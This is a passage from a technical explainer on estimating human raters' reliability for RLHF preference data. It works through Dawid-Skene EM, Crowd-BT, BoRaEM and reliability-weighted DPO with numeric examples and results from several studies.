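This is greatest when β × margin is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time, so the best margin is about 2.4 for the skilled rater and 12 for the careless one. For the skilled rater, a pair at a margin of 0.5 is worth about 13% as much as the best pair, and one at a margin of 10 about 1%. The assumption fails for answers that differ in one important detail, such as a president's name, but the formula still explains why a team with careless raters should prefer clear contrasts. The team can instead keep the close calls and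 find better raters.

Simulations of a related problem, finding the best item in a fixed list, also show that noise reduces the benefit of choosing pairs well. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026), 45 well-chosen comparisons of 15 items found the best one 85.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% for all 105 possible comparisons. With the noisiest answers, the rates fell to 65.2% and 67.5%.

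Early in training, clear contrasts are the safer choice, because a new reward model hasn't learned the obvious differences and estimates its own uncertainty poorly. Later, it already predicts those labels correctly, so more of them hardly change it. RLTHF could begin with close calls only because GPT-4o already got about three-quarters of the labels right. Choosing which pairs to label can also help less when labels are plentiful. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), choosing pairs as results came in gave the best ranking of 100 items until the number of comparisons passed about 15,000, or three for every possible pair.

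The choice also depends on how the trained model will be used. A filter that separates dangerous answers from acceptable ones can learn mostly from clear contrasts, but a reward model that chooses among several good answers needs comparisons between good answers, because wide margins reduce coverage, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. Those comparisons are worth buying only from raters who can tell the answers apart.

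Very clear contrasts also reveal little about how reliable each rater is. At a margin of 10, a rater with β = 1 makes about one mistake in 22,000 comparisons and a rater with β = 0.5 about one in 150, so after 100 comparisons both would probably have a perfect record. At a margin of 2.4, the first would make about 8 mistakes in 100 comparisons and the second about 23. Very clear contrasts do expose a spammer, who gets half of them wrong.

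## Estimating raters' error rates without an answer key

A team can measure raters' accuracy directly by mixing gold questions into their work. The team already knows the answers to these questions, so it can count how many each rater gets right.

The share of gold questions a rater gets right only estimates their true accuracy. With n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At an accuracy of 0.7, that is 0.14 after 10 questions and 0.05 after 100. Suppose a team drops everyone who scores below 70%, the cutoff that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used. With 10 questions, it would drop 12% of the raters whose true accuracy is 0.8 and keep 38% of those whose true accuracy is 0.6. With 100 questions, it would drop less than 1% of the first group and keep about 2% of the second.

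Testing 50 raters on 100 gold questions each takes 5,000 answers, all on items whose labels are already known. Someone also has to write the answer key, and raters can learn to recognise questions that the team reuses.

Preferences add another difficulty, because RLHF tasks are mostly open-ended and rarely have a single correct response (Huang, Zong and colleagues, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, 2026). The question about South Africa's president can serve as a gold question because the facts settle it, but a choice between two decent letters of condolence can't, because the answer key would only reflect the taste of whoever wrote it. A team can limit its gold questions to pairs in which one output is obviously better, but those catch spammers and hardly separate a good rater from a fair one.

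### Reading accuracy from agreement

The rate at which raters agree can take the place of the answer key. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. The agreement rate is then (1 + c₁c₂)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives c₁c₂.

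Three raters form three pairs, which give three products for three unknowns:

c₁² = (c₁c₂ × c₁c₃) / c₂c₃

If three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the first agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. These agreement rates are enough to recover the first rater's accuracy without an answer key. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives c₁c₂ = 0.16, c₁c₃ = 0.16 and c₂c₃ = 0.04. Then c₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first rater's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

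Two raters are too few, because they give one product for two unknowns. A third rater who guesses doesn't help, since every product involving that rater is zero. The calculation also has a second solution, c₁ = −0.8. Raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would agree with one another just as often, and if the correct answers were also reversed, every vote would be the same. To rule out this second solution, researchers usually assume that most raters do better than chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that with three or more possible answers this assumption is unnecessary, provided that at least three raters differ from chance and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options.

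### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for this problem comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that, given this label, raters err independently. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each answer for each true answer. A rater who leans towards the left-hand output might have this one:

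| Truth | Rater picks left | Rater picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Right is better | 0.35 | 0.65 |

This rater is 13 times as likely to pick the right-hand output when it is better than when it is worse (0.65/0.05). For the left-hand output, the ratio is only 2.7. Their vote for the right-hand output is much stronger evidence than their vote for the left-hand one, but a single accuracy of 0.8 would not show this difference. A spammer who always picks left has two identical rows, so their vote is equally likely whichever output is better and provides no evidence about which one is.

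### One good rater against two weak ones

If the raters' accuracies are known, we can find the most likely answer by multiplying probabilities. Suppose raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 compare outputs A and B, which are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. The first rater picks A and the other two pick B.

If A is better, the first rater is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior probability of A, meaning its probability given the votes, is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the first rater's vote outweighs the other two combined.

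Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds for A, (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each rater adds a fixed weight to the side they voted for:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

These are called log-odds weights. If the accuracies are right and the errors are independent, no other way of combining the votes is correct more often.

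| Rule | Weight for A | Weight for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | B |
| Weights proportional to accuracy | 0.9 | 1.2 | B |
| Log-odds weights | 2.20 | 0.81 | A |

With these three raters, majority vote and weights proportional to accuracy both give the right answer 79% of the time, which is worse than asking the first rater alone. Log-odds weights give the right answer 90% of the time because the first rater's answer always wins. Outvoting the first rater would take six raters with an accuracy of 0.6.

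Weights proportional to accuracy give too much influence to a rater who guesses, whose weight of 0.5 is more than half that of the best rater. Log-odds weights give a guesser zero weight and a rater who is usually wrong a negative weight, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Rozza and colleagues show that with K possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the weight becomes log(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)). Suppose the same three people pick the best of four outputs, and the two weak raters again agree. They would seldom choose the same wrong output by coincidence, so their agreement now counts for more, and the probability of A falls from 0.8 to 0.55.

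### Estimating labels and raters in turn

In practice, the team knows neither the true labels nor the raters' accuracies. Knowing either would make the other easy to estimate, so Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating each one.

The E-step estimates the labels. Let w_i(k) be the probability that the true label of item i is k, π_k the share of all items whose true label is k, and C_j(k, l) the probability that rater j answers l when the truth is k. Then

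w_i(k) = π_k × Π_j C_j(k, j's answer) / (the same expression summed over all labels)

where Π_j multiplies over everyone who judged the item. The M-step uses these probabilities to estimate the confusion matrices again:

C_j(k, l) = (sum of w_i(k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of w_i(k) over all the items that j judged)

This counts how often the rater answered l when the truth was k, with each item counted as a fraction. The new π_k is the average of w_i(k) over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

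The table shows one round for five raters and six pairs of outputs. The example assumes that each rater has a single accuracy and that A and B are equally common, which keeps the arithmetic short. The starting probabilities are the shares of votes, as in *Learning From Crowds* by Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010).

| Pair | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Share of votes for A | Probability of A after one round |
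|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | A | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 3 | B | B | A | B | B | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | B | B | B | A | A | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 5 | A | A | B | B | A | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The first step of the round is to estimate each rater's accuracy as the average vote share of their answers. Rater 1's six answers had vote shares of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.67. Rater 2 gave the same answers, so the estimate is the same. Raters 3 and 5 get 0.57, and Rater 4 gets 0.53.

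The E-step then estimates the labels again with these accuracies. For pair 6, the odds from Raters 1 and 2 multiply to 4 in favour of B, and the odds from the other three multiply to 1.95 in favour of A. So B now has a probability of 0.67, although three of the five raters chose A. In the next two rounds, the estimated accuracy of Raters 1 and 2 rises to 0.79 and then 0.94, and keeps rising towards 1.

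### When the estimates mislead

Raters 1 and 2 look excellent because they never disagree, but the same would be true if one person were running both accounts. The method estimates skill only from agreement, so it counts shared mistakes as skill.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports a case in which Dawid-Skene was much less accurate than majority vote. The raters were 13 AI agents, meaning language models with different prompts or tools, and they answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. Six agents used the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and were right 43% to 49% of the time. Four used versions of a stronger model, Qwen 2.5, and were right 76% to 83% of the time. Majority vote was right on 62.4% of the questions and Dawid-Skene on 50.0%. Dawid-Skene's answers matched the most common answer of the six Llama agents on 98.8% of the questions,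 and it ranked these agents as the most reliable. With 13 simulated raters who erred independently, the same program was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for majority vote.

Berti-Equille's remedy gives agents built on the same model roughly one vote between them. This raised accuracy on MMLU to 71.6%, but it usually lowered accuracy in groups where the largest set of agents sharing a model was also the best. Neither of two statistics based on unlabelled answers reliably distinguished these groups from the ones where the remedy helped. Choosing the agent that scored best on 20 labelled questions did better than every method of combining votes on three of the four tests.

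Rozza and colleagues got better results with nine language models chosen for their variety. Estimating the weights by EM added 5.5 percentage points over counting the models equally, and did about as well as fitting the weights to questions with known answers. Human raters can resemble either group. Raters who all prefer longer answers make the same mistakes, and so do raters who paste the question into the same chatbot.

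EM can also stop at a poor solution. No round makes the observed votes less probable, but EM may reach a solution that no small change improves, even though a quite different one would fit better. Raykar and colleagues suggest starting from several different points and keeping the best fit, but the best fit can be wrong. When each model gave only one answer, Rozza and colleagues found a degenerate solution that fitted the votes better than the one they used. Starting from the majority vote makes EM less likely to settle on the solution with all the labels swapped, unless most raters are usually wrong.

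The last problem is that small samples make log-odds weights unreliable. For a rater with a true accuracy of 0.7, the correct weight is 0.85. After 10 labels, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 0.14. An estimate one standard error too low gives a weight of 0.2, and one standard error too high gives 1.7. After 100 labels, the range is 0.6 to 1.1. These figures assume that the true labels are known, so estimates from agreement are usually worse. In the example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the accuracy estimates depend on distinguishing an agreement rate of 52% from 50%, but with 100 shared questions, the standard error of that rate is 5 percentage points.

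Many raters give few labels. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) lists six public datasets of human labels. In one, 164 raters gave an average of 34 labels each, with a standard deviation of 79, so a few raters must have given a large share of the labels.

A rater with 10 right answers out of 10 would get an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, so no number of other raters could outvote them. The usual protection is a prior, which works like adding imaginary labels to every rater's record. If the prior is worth seven right answers and three wrong ones, that rater's estimated accuracy becomes 17/20, or 0.85.

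### Hard items

The Dawid-Skene model treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult, so a rater who happens to get the hard ones looks less accurate than they are. When raters compare pairs, the estimated label of an ambiguous pair is uncertain, so even a correct answer earns only part of the credit. Huang and colleagues, who apply the model to preference votes, nevertheless claim that it does not unfairly penalise a rater who gets hard items.

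Differences in difficulty between cases also undermine the assumption that raters make errors independently. Raykar and colleagues note that nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their answers agree more on such cases than we would expect from their overall accuracy.

Whitehill and colleagues added difficulty in 2009, in a model called GLAD. In the notation of Wullschleger and colleagues, the probability that rater j labels item i correctly is

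σ(θ_j × e^(γ_i))

where θ_j is the rater's ability and e^(γ_i) is larger for easier items. The formula has the same shape as σ(β × margin), with ability in place of β and easiness in place of the margin, though models of comparisons can also work out the margin from the scores of the two outputs.

Later models add more detail about each item. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) also estimates how sharply an item separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily someone can guess the answer. The data often don't contain enough information to estimate all of these properties well. When Wullschleger and colleagues fitted similar models with and without the true labels, the two sets of estimates of raters' ability were similar on five of the six datasets. The estimates of difficulty matched less well, and those of guessing matched worst.

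### Training a classifier at the same time

Raykar and colleagues estimated rater accuracy while training a classifier that predicts the label from the item itself. In the E-step, the classifier's prediction for each item replaces the overall share π_k, and the M-step retrains the classifier on the new label probabilities. The classifier works like an extra rater. In the example with one good rater and two weak ones, the votes gave A odds of 4 to 1, or a posterior of 0.8. If the classifier gave A only a 10% chance, the posterior would fall to 0.31.

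They tested this on medical images in which a biopsy had shown whether each suspicious area was cancerous. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen cancerous area above a randomly chosen benign one.

| Labels used for training | Mammograms, five simulated radiologists | Breast MRI, four real radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.882 | 0.828 |
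| Estimated jointly with the classifier | 0.913 | 0.879 |
| Biopsy results | 0.915 | 0.909 |

The test with simulated radiologists favoured the method because the two experts and three novices erred exactly as the model assumes. In a similar simulation, estimating the labels first and then training the classifier gave 0.884, compared with 0.905 for doing both together. The MRI result is more realistic but comes from only 75 suspicious areas.

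### How much better than majority vote

Recent tests with AI models as raters show moderate gains. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) had several models label images and videos, then combined the labels using full confusion matrices.

| Task | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in videos | 7 models | 92.4% | 93.8% | 1.4 |
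| Objects in photographs | 4 models | 78.6% | 83.1% | 4.5 |
| Types of food | 4 models | 76.9% | 82.7% | 5.8 |
| Bird species | 3 models and 1 simulated rater | 85.8% | 91.5% | 5.7 |

The simulated rater in the bird task was right 60% of the time, which gave the method an obviously weak rater to find.

The evidence from human labels is less encouraging. In *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), majority vote did better than most of the more complex models on many of ten real datasets, and the best earlier method beat it only by a small margin. Wullschleger and colleagues compared majority vote, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and several other models on their six datasets. Models that account for item difficulty came first on four, but only by small margins. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of animals that are easy to mistake for one particular other species, because its confusion matrix can record that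 kind of error.

The room for improvement over majority vote also varies. One of the six datasets has about 51 labels per image, and majority vote is already right 99.2% of the time. On a music genre dataset with about four labels per clip, it is right only 69.7% of the time. The raters' average accuracy is higher, at 73.3%, probably because some of the less accurate raters labelled many of the clips. Weighting can help more on data like this.

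Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so agreement between raters can't be measured. A team collecting 5,000 labels from 50 raters could have everyone judge the same 20 pairs, but this would use a fifth of the labels, and the estimate for a rater with an accuracy of 0.7 would still have a standard error of about 0.10. Training a reward model jointly with rater accuracy could replace some of these repeated labels, because raters who never judged the same pair can be compared through the model's predictions.

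## Estimating rater skill and output quality together from comparisons

We can compare two raters who never judged the same pair if their pairs share outputs. If one rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, a third who prefers C to A conflicts with their combined preferences. The Dawid-Skene model cannot detect this conflict because it treats each pair's hidden label as unrelated to the others. Models built for comparisons instead give each output a score, so 100 scores determine the right answers for all 4,950 pairs of 100 outputs.

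The scores also show how hard each pair was, and a mistake on an easy pair is stronger evidence that a rater is careless. A careless rater (β = 0.2) is only 1.3 times as likely as a skilled one (β = 1) to make a mistake when the scores differ by 0.5, but 7.5 times as likely when they differ by 3.

### Two models of a mistake

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compare several models that estimate scores and skill together. The best known is Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013. It gives each rater a probability η:

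P(a preferred to b) = η × σ(r_a − r_b) + (1 − η) × σ(r_b − r_a)

The rater behaves as if they made an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice, then reported it with probability η and reported the opposite otherwise. The alternative, the Boltzmann model, multiplies the margin r_w − r_l by the rater's skill β_s, so the probability of the choice is σ(β_s × (r_w − r_l)), where w is the output that rater s picked and l is the other one. The table gives the chance of picking the better output under each model.

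| Rater | Margin 0.5 | Margin 3 | Margin 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 or β = 1 | 62% | 95% | 99.995% |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | 57% | 77% | 80% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.4 | 55% | 77% | 98% |
| η = 0.5 or β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| η = 0 or β = −1 | 38% | 5% | 0.005% |

A rater with β = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and one with β = 0 guesses. One with β = −1 prefers the worse output as consistently as a skilled rater prefers the better one. (Such a rater may be malicious or confused about the instructions, or may simply have different taste.)

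The two imperfect raters behave similarly at margins of 0.5 and 3 but very differently at 10. Crowd-BT suits a rater who stops paying attention once every several comparisons, and so makes mistakes even on obvious pairs, while the Boltzmann model suits one who sees large differences but misses small ones.

The Boltzmann model therefore penalizes misclicks heavily. Suppose a good rater judges 100 pairs, all with a margin of 10, and clicks the wrong button once. The β that best fits this record is 0.46, because a rater with β = 1 would almost never make such a mistake. Crowd-BT would estimate η at 0.99, which seems a fairer description of the rater.

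*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses a third description, in which the rater makes a Bradley-Terry choice with probability q and otherwise picks at random. This is equivalent to Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q)/2. Because q cannot be negative, the worst possible rater in this model guesses every time.

### How BoRaEM fits the Boltzmann model

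Fitting the model means finding the scores and skills that make the observed choices most probable. Finding either set is a standard problem when the other is known. But the formula multiplies scores by skills, so estimating both together can have several local optima.

Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, uses EM, which also fits the Dawid-Skene model. For each comparison they add an artificial hidden variable, ω, with a Pólya-Gamma distribution. It has no meaning outside the algebra. Let m be β_s × (r_w − r_l), the margin multiplied by the rater's skill. For a known ω, the log-probability of the choice is, apart from a constant,

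m/2 − ω × m²/2

This is a quadratic, which has an exact maximum that a program can calculate directly. Nobody knows ω, so each round of EM uses its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(m/2) / (2m)

This is 0.25 when m is 0, 0.15 when m is 3 or −3, and 0.05 when m is 10 or −10.

With the scores held fixed, the new skill of rater s is

β_s = Σ d / (2 × Σ κ d²)

where d is the score of the output the rater picked minus the score of the other one, and the sums run over all of that rater's comparisons. Suppose two raters each start with β = 0.8 and judge four pairs with known margins.

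| Rater | Margin 3 | Margin 2 | Margin 1 | Margin 0.5 | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | right | right | right | wrong | 1.02 |
| Rater 2 | wrong | right | right | right | 0.09 |

Both raters were right three times out of four. Σ d is 3 + 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 5.5 for Rater 1 and 0.5 for Rater 2. The denominator is 5.38 for both, so their skills differ only because they got different pairs wrong.

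With the skills held fixed, the scores solve a system of linear equations, one for each output j:

Σ β_s² κ (r_j − r_other) = ½ × (Σ β_s over j's wins − Σ β_s over j's losses)

The sum on the left runs over all of j's comparisons. A rater with β = 0 drops out of both sides, and if a rater's β is negative, j's wins with that rater count as losses.

Suppose a rater with β = 1 picks A over B, while two raters with β = 0.2 pick B. If A and B start with equal scores, κ is 0.25. The left side is 0.25 × (1 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.27 times the margin, and the right side is ½ × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so A moves ahead by 1.11. If all three raters had β = 1, B would move ahead by 0.67. For larger sets of outputs, the equations determine every score difference as long as the comparisons link all the outputs, directly or through other outputs.

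BoRaEM alternates between the two updates several times, recalculates κ, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It starts with every skill at 0.8 and every score at zero. (The printed algorithm updates the skills first, but with all scores at zero this would set every β to zero and leave it there. The program presumably updates the scores first.)

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Shejole and colleagues argue that no round of EM lowers the likelihood of the observed choices, and that the estimates converge to a point where the gradient of the likelihood is zero, although such a point can still be a poor local solution.

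Their theorem covers the step in each round where BoRaEM updates skills and scores. Under certain conditions, every local solution of that step lies within a certain distance of the step's best one. The distance is zero only if one skill per rater and one score per output can fit the step's targets exactly. The theorem does not guarantee that BoRaEM finds the most probable scores and skills overall, or that its estimates are close to the true ones.

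The theorem's conditions are also far from practice, so the case for BoRaEM rests on its experiments. All scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a rater with β = 1 would pick the better output at most 55% of the time. The number of comparisons must be many times the number of raters multiplied by the number of outputs. In the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is 37 million, but there are only about 250,000 comparisons. The proof also assumes that no rater's pairs form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Loops would be almost certain with as many random comparisons per rater as the theorem requires.

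### Fixing the scale and the direction

Doubling every score and halving every β doesn't change the probability of any choice, so the data can't determine the scale, and BoRaEM sets it by convention. After each round, it shifts the scores to average zero, scales them to a root mean square of 1, and rescales the skills to compensate.

A rater's β therefore depends on the other outputs in the dataset. If a team added enough broken answers to double the spread of true scores, the same raters would get a β twice as high. Values from different projects are comparable only if the projects share outputs or a scale. The paper defines β as lying between −1 and 1, but the printed updates do not enforce those limits, and Rater 1's β above already exceeds 1. Crowd-BT avoids this problem because η is a probability, and changing it cannot offset a change in the scale of the scores.

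Both models also have a mirror-image solution, as agreement rates do. Reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves the likelihood unchanged. In Crowd-BT, the same happens when the sign of every score is reversed and each η is replaced with 1 − η. Starting every β at 0.8 steers BoRaEM towards the solution in which most raters are right.

That does not help if good raters and perverse ones, who rank everything backwards, are equally common. In one set of simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew each β uniformly from the range −1 to 1. The resulting data are as likely to come from the reversed scores as from the true ones, so no method can choose the right direction better than chance. BoRaEM and Crowd-BT nevertheless ordered the items accurately, which suggests that the evaluation flipped reversed rankings. A team without an answer key would need a few gold questions to do the same.

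### Results on faces and reading passages

Both real datasets have outside answers to check the estimated scores against. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, picking the older person each time. In the Passage dataset, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of 472 texts, judging which was harder to read. Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the estimated scores order correctly, judged by the people's real ages or the texts' standard reading levels.

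| Method | FaceAge accuracy | Passage accuracy | Running time on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 seconds |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 seconds |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 seconds |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 seconds |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 seconds |

HBTL (Jin et al., 2020) uses the same Boltzmann model as BoRaEM but fits it differently, so their nearly identical accuracy is unsurprising. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. FactorBT assumes that a rater sometimes ignores the items and reacts to something irrelevant, such as which side of the screen an item is on.

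On FaceAge, modelling rater skill improves on plain Bradley-Terry by only 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already tested raters with gold questions (pairs of people with a large age gap) and removed those who did badly, which probably left few raters for the models to discount. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, enough for many individual mistakes to cancel out. Some people also look younger than they are, which misleads good and bad raters alike.

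The gain is larger on the Passage dataset, for which Shejole and colleagues found no record of screening. BoRaEM adds about 1.5 points and Crowd-BT about 2. The dataset is small, so Crowd-BT's 0.4-point lead is weak evidence that it describes these raters better. If it does, one explanation would be that raters sometimes stopped paying attention, since Crowd-BT allows for mistakes on obvious pairs.

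### More spammers, fewer comparisons

Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to both datasets to see what happens without screening. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. They also tested a mix of all three. Each spammer made about as many comparisons as a real rater. At the highest level, there were eight spammers for every ten real raters, so spammers made up 44.4% of all raters.

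On FaceAge, BoRaEM and HBTL stayed the most accurate, Crowd-BT and FactorBT were somewhat less accurate, and plain Bradley-Terry's accuracy fell substantially. Reversed answers distort the estimates more than random ones. On a pair with a true margin of 3, plain Bradley-Terry would estimate a margin of 1.1 if 44.4% of the labels came from random clickers, and only 0.2 if those labels came from raters who reverse their answers. A model that gives the reversing raters a negative β can recover nearly all of the lost information.

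The test suits the Boltzmann model because the artificial raters match special cases of the model. Raters who click at random have a β of 0, and those who always pick the left-hand item effectively do too, if the program shuffles the sides. Real raters who become careless over the day fit the model less well. The share of spammers also stayed below half, so the honest raters could still determine the direction of the scores.

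Estimating rater skill reduces accuracy when each rater makes few comparisons. In simulations with no perverse raters, 500 raters compared 100 items. With 2,000 comparisons in total, or four per rater, plain Bradley-Terry was more accurate than three models that estimate skill, BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT. The skill models did better with enough comparisons per rater. BoRaEM and HBTL beat Crowd-BT up to about 20 comparisons per rater.

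Each face in FaceAge appears in many comparisons, but in preference data for language models, a chatbot's answer often appears in only one pair, judged by one rater. A single choice is far too little data to fit a separate score for each answer, so a reward model has to supply the scores. Shejole and colleagues leave an RLHF version of their method to future work.

### Priors for raters with few comparisons

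Suppose a new rater has judged two pairs, each with a margin of 3, and was wrong both times. In Aczel and colleagues' model, the most probable q is 0, so the rater would lose all influence after two answers. A prior prevents this. With one included, their update for q is

q = (Σ γ + a − 1) / (n + a + b − 2)

where n is the rater's number of comparisons, γ is the current probability that a given choice was a real judgement and not a guess, and a and b set the prior, a Beta distribution.

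*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a = 10 and b = 2 in a similar model. In the formula above, these values are equivalent to ten extra comparisons, nine of them real judgements, and give the new rater a q of 0.79. But the prior also inflates q for spammers. A rater who has judged 100 such pairs and got half of them wrong still has a q of 0.31; without the prior, it would be 0.

To build a test of how well AI models understand emotion in videos, Gao and colleagues had people watch two videos and choose the one that ranked higher on a single quality, such as how positive the emotion was, or call them similar. In their model, a guess is equally likely to be any of the three answers. Each rater has a separate reliability for each quality, and for emotions shown by people in the video and emotions felt by the viewer. This partly answers the objection that one number per rater is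 too crude, but each estimate then uses fewer of the rater's answers, so the prior matters more. Liu and colleagues describe other models in which β varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

The study collected 35,639 comparisons. To check the method, the researchers hid most of the existing scores for one quality and estimated them again from comparisons. The new scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the originals, which were averages over up to 15 people. The check tested the whole procedure, including a second prior that keeps each video's score near a preliminary one until the video has enough comparisons, so it does not show how much the reliability prior helped.

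BoRaEM's prior pulls in the opposite direction, because it is a normal distribution centred on β = 0. It adds 1 to Σ κ d² in the skill update, which lowers rater 1's new β from 1.02 to 0.74. A rater with a single comparison on a close pair would get a β near zero. BoRaEM treats newcomers almost as spammers until they have a record, while Gao and colleagues treat them as reliable. It makes sense to trust newcomers who have been screened and to doubt those on an open crowdsourcing site. A team with enough data could centre the prior on the average skill of its own raters.

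### Skill in best-worst choices

The maxdiff model of best-worst choices can include skill in the same way, by multiplying every score difference by the rater's β:

P(b best, w worst) = exp(β_s(u_b − u_w)) / Σ exp(β_s(u_i − u_j))

Take again four answers with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1.

| Rater | Picks the true best and worst | Picks them the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 32% | 0.6% |
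| β = 0.2 | 12% | 5% |
| β = 0 | 8% | 8% |
| β = −1 | 0.6% | 32% |

One such choice can reveal more about a rater than one comparison. A complete reversal is 14 times as likely from a guesser as from a rater with β = 1. In a single comparison of the best answer with the worst, a mistake is only about four times as likely from the guesser. However, the rater has to read four answers instead of two, and many choices fall between the two extremes and reveal less.

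A team could not copy a rater's skill, β, from pairwise comparisons to best-worst choices without adjusting it. With two items, the maxdiff model doubles the margin between them, so a rater who behaves the same way in both formats would have half the β in best-worst choices. A single β also assumes that the rater is as good at finding the worst answer as the best. Someone who spots dangerous answers easily but cannot rank good ones would need a separate β for each pick.

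BoRaEM's updates cannot be applied directly to best-worst choices either, because they depend on the logistic formula for two outcomes, and a best-worst choice from four answers has twelve possible ones. Splitting each choice into the five pairwise comparisons it implies would make the updates usable, but would exaggerate the evidence about the rater because those comparisons are not independent. Fitting the formula above by gradient descent avoids this problem. Shejole, Aczel, Gao and their colleagues all worked with pairs, so their experiments do not show how accurately a team could estimate rater skill from best-worst choices.

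## Weighting raters while training a language model

Preference data for language models often has too few labels per pair and per answer to show which raters are reliable. But the model being trained gives a probability that one answer is better than the other, which can be used to check each label. Three recent methods account for rater reliability at different points. RE-PO weights each label by the rater's reliability and the model's prediction. RGPO combines several votes on a pair before training, then weights the pair by how well the raters agreed. REALM includes each rater's expertise in the formula that predicts their labels.

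### How RE-PO weights a label

Cao and colleagues use the Crowd-BT model, in which a rater reports the correct answer with probability η, but with DPO's implied rewards in place of fitted scores. If the language model gives the rater's choice a probability of p, the label is correct with probability

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose a rater has a reliability (η) of 0.6. If the model assigns the rater's label a probability of 0.8, the label's weight is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86. If the model assigns it only 0.2, the weight is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27. The log-odds of the weight is the sum of the log-odds of the model's probability and of the rater's reliability. The model contributes 1.39 in the first case and −1.39 in the second, while the rater contributes only 0.41 in both.

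The loss for the pair is then

−w × log p − (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the rater's choice in proportion to 1 − p, and the new loss changes this factor to w − p.

| Model's probability for the rater's choice | Push in DPO | Weight, η = 0.9 | Push, η = 0.9 | Weight, η = 0.6 | Push, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
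| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

DPO reacts most strongly to labels that strongly contradict the model, while RE-PO gives them almost no weight. By Cao and colleagues' formula, w is larger than p whenever η is above 0.5, so training still moves the model toward the rater's choice, however weakly. The direction reverses only for raters with an η below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues describe a very low weight as reversing it.

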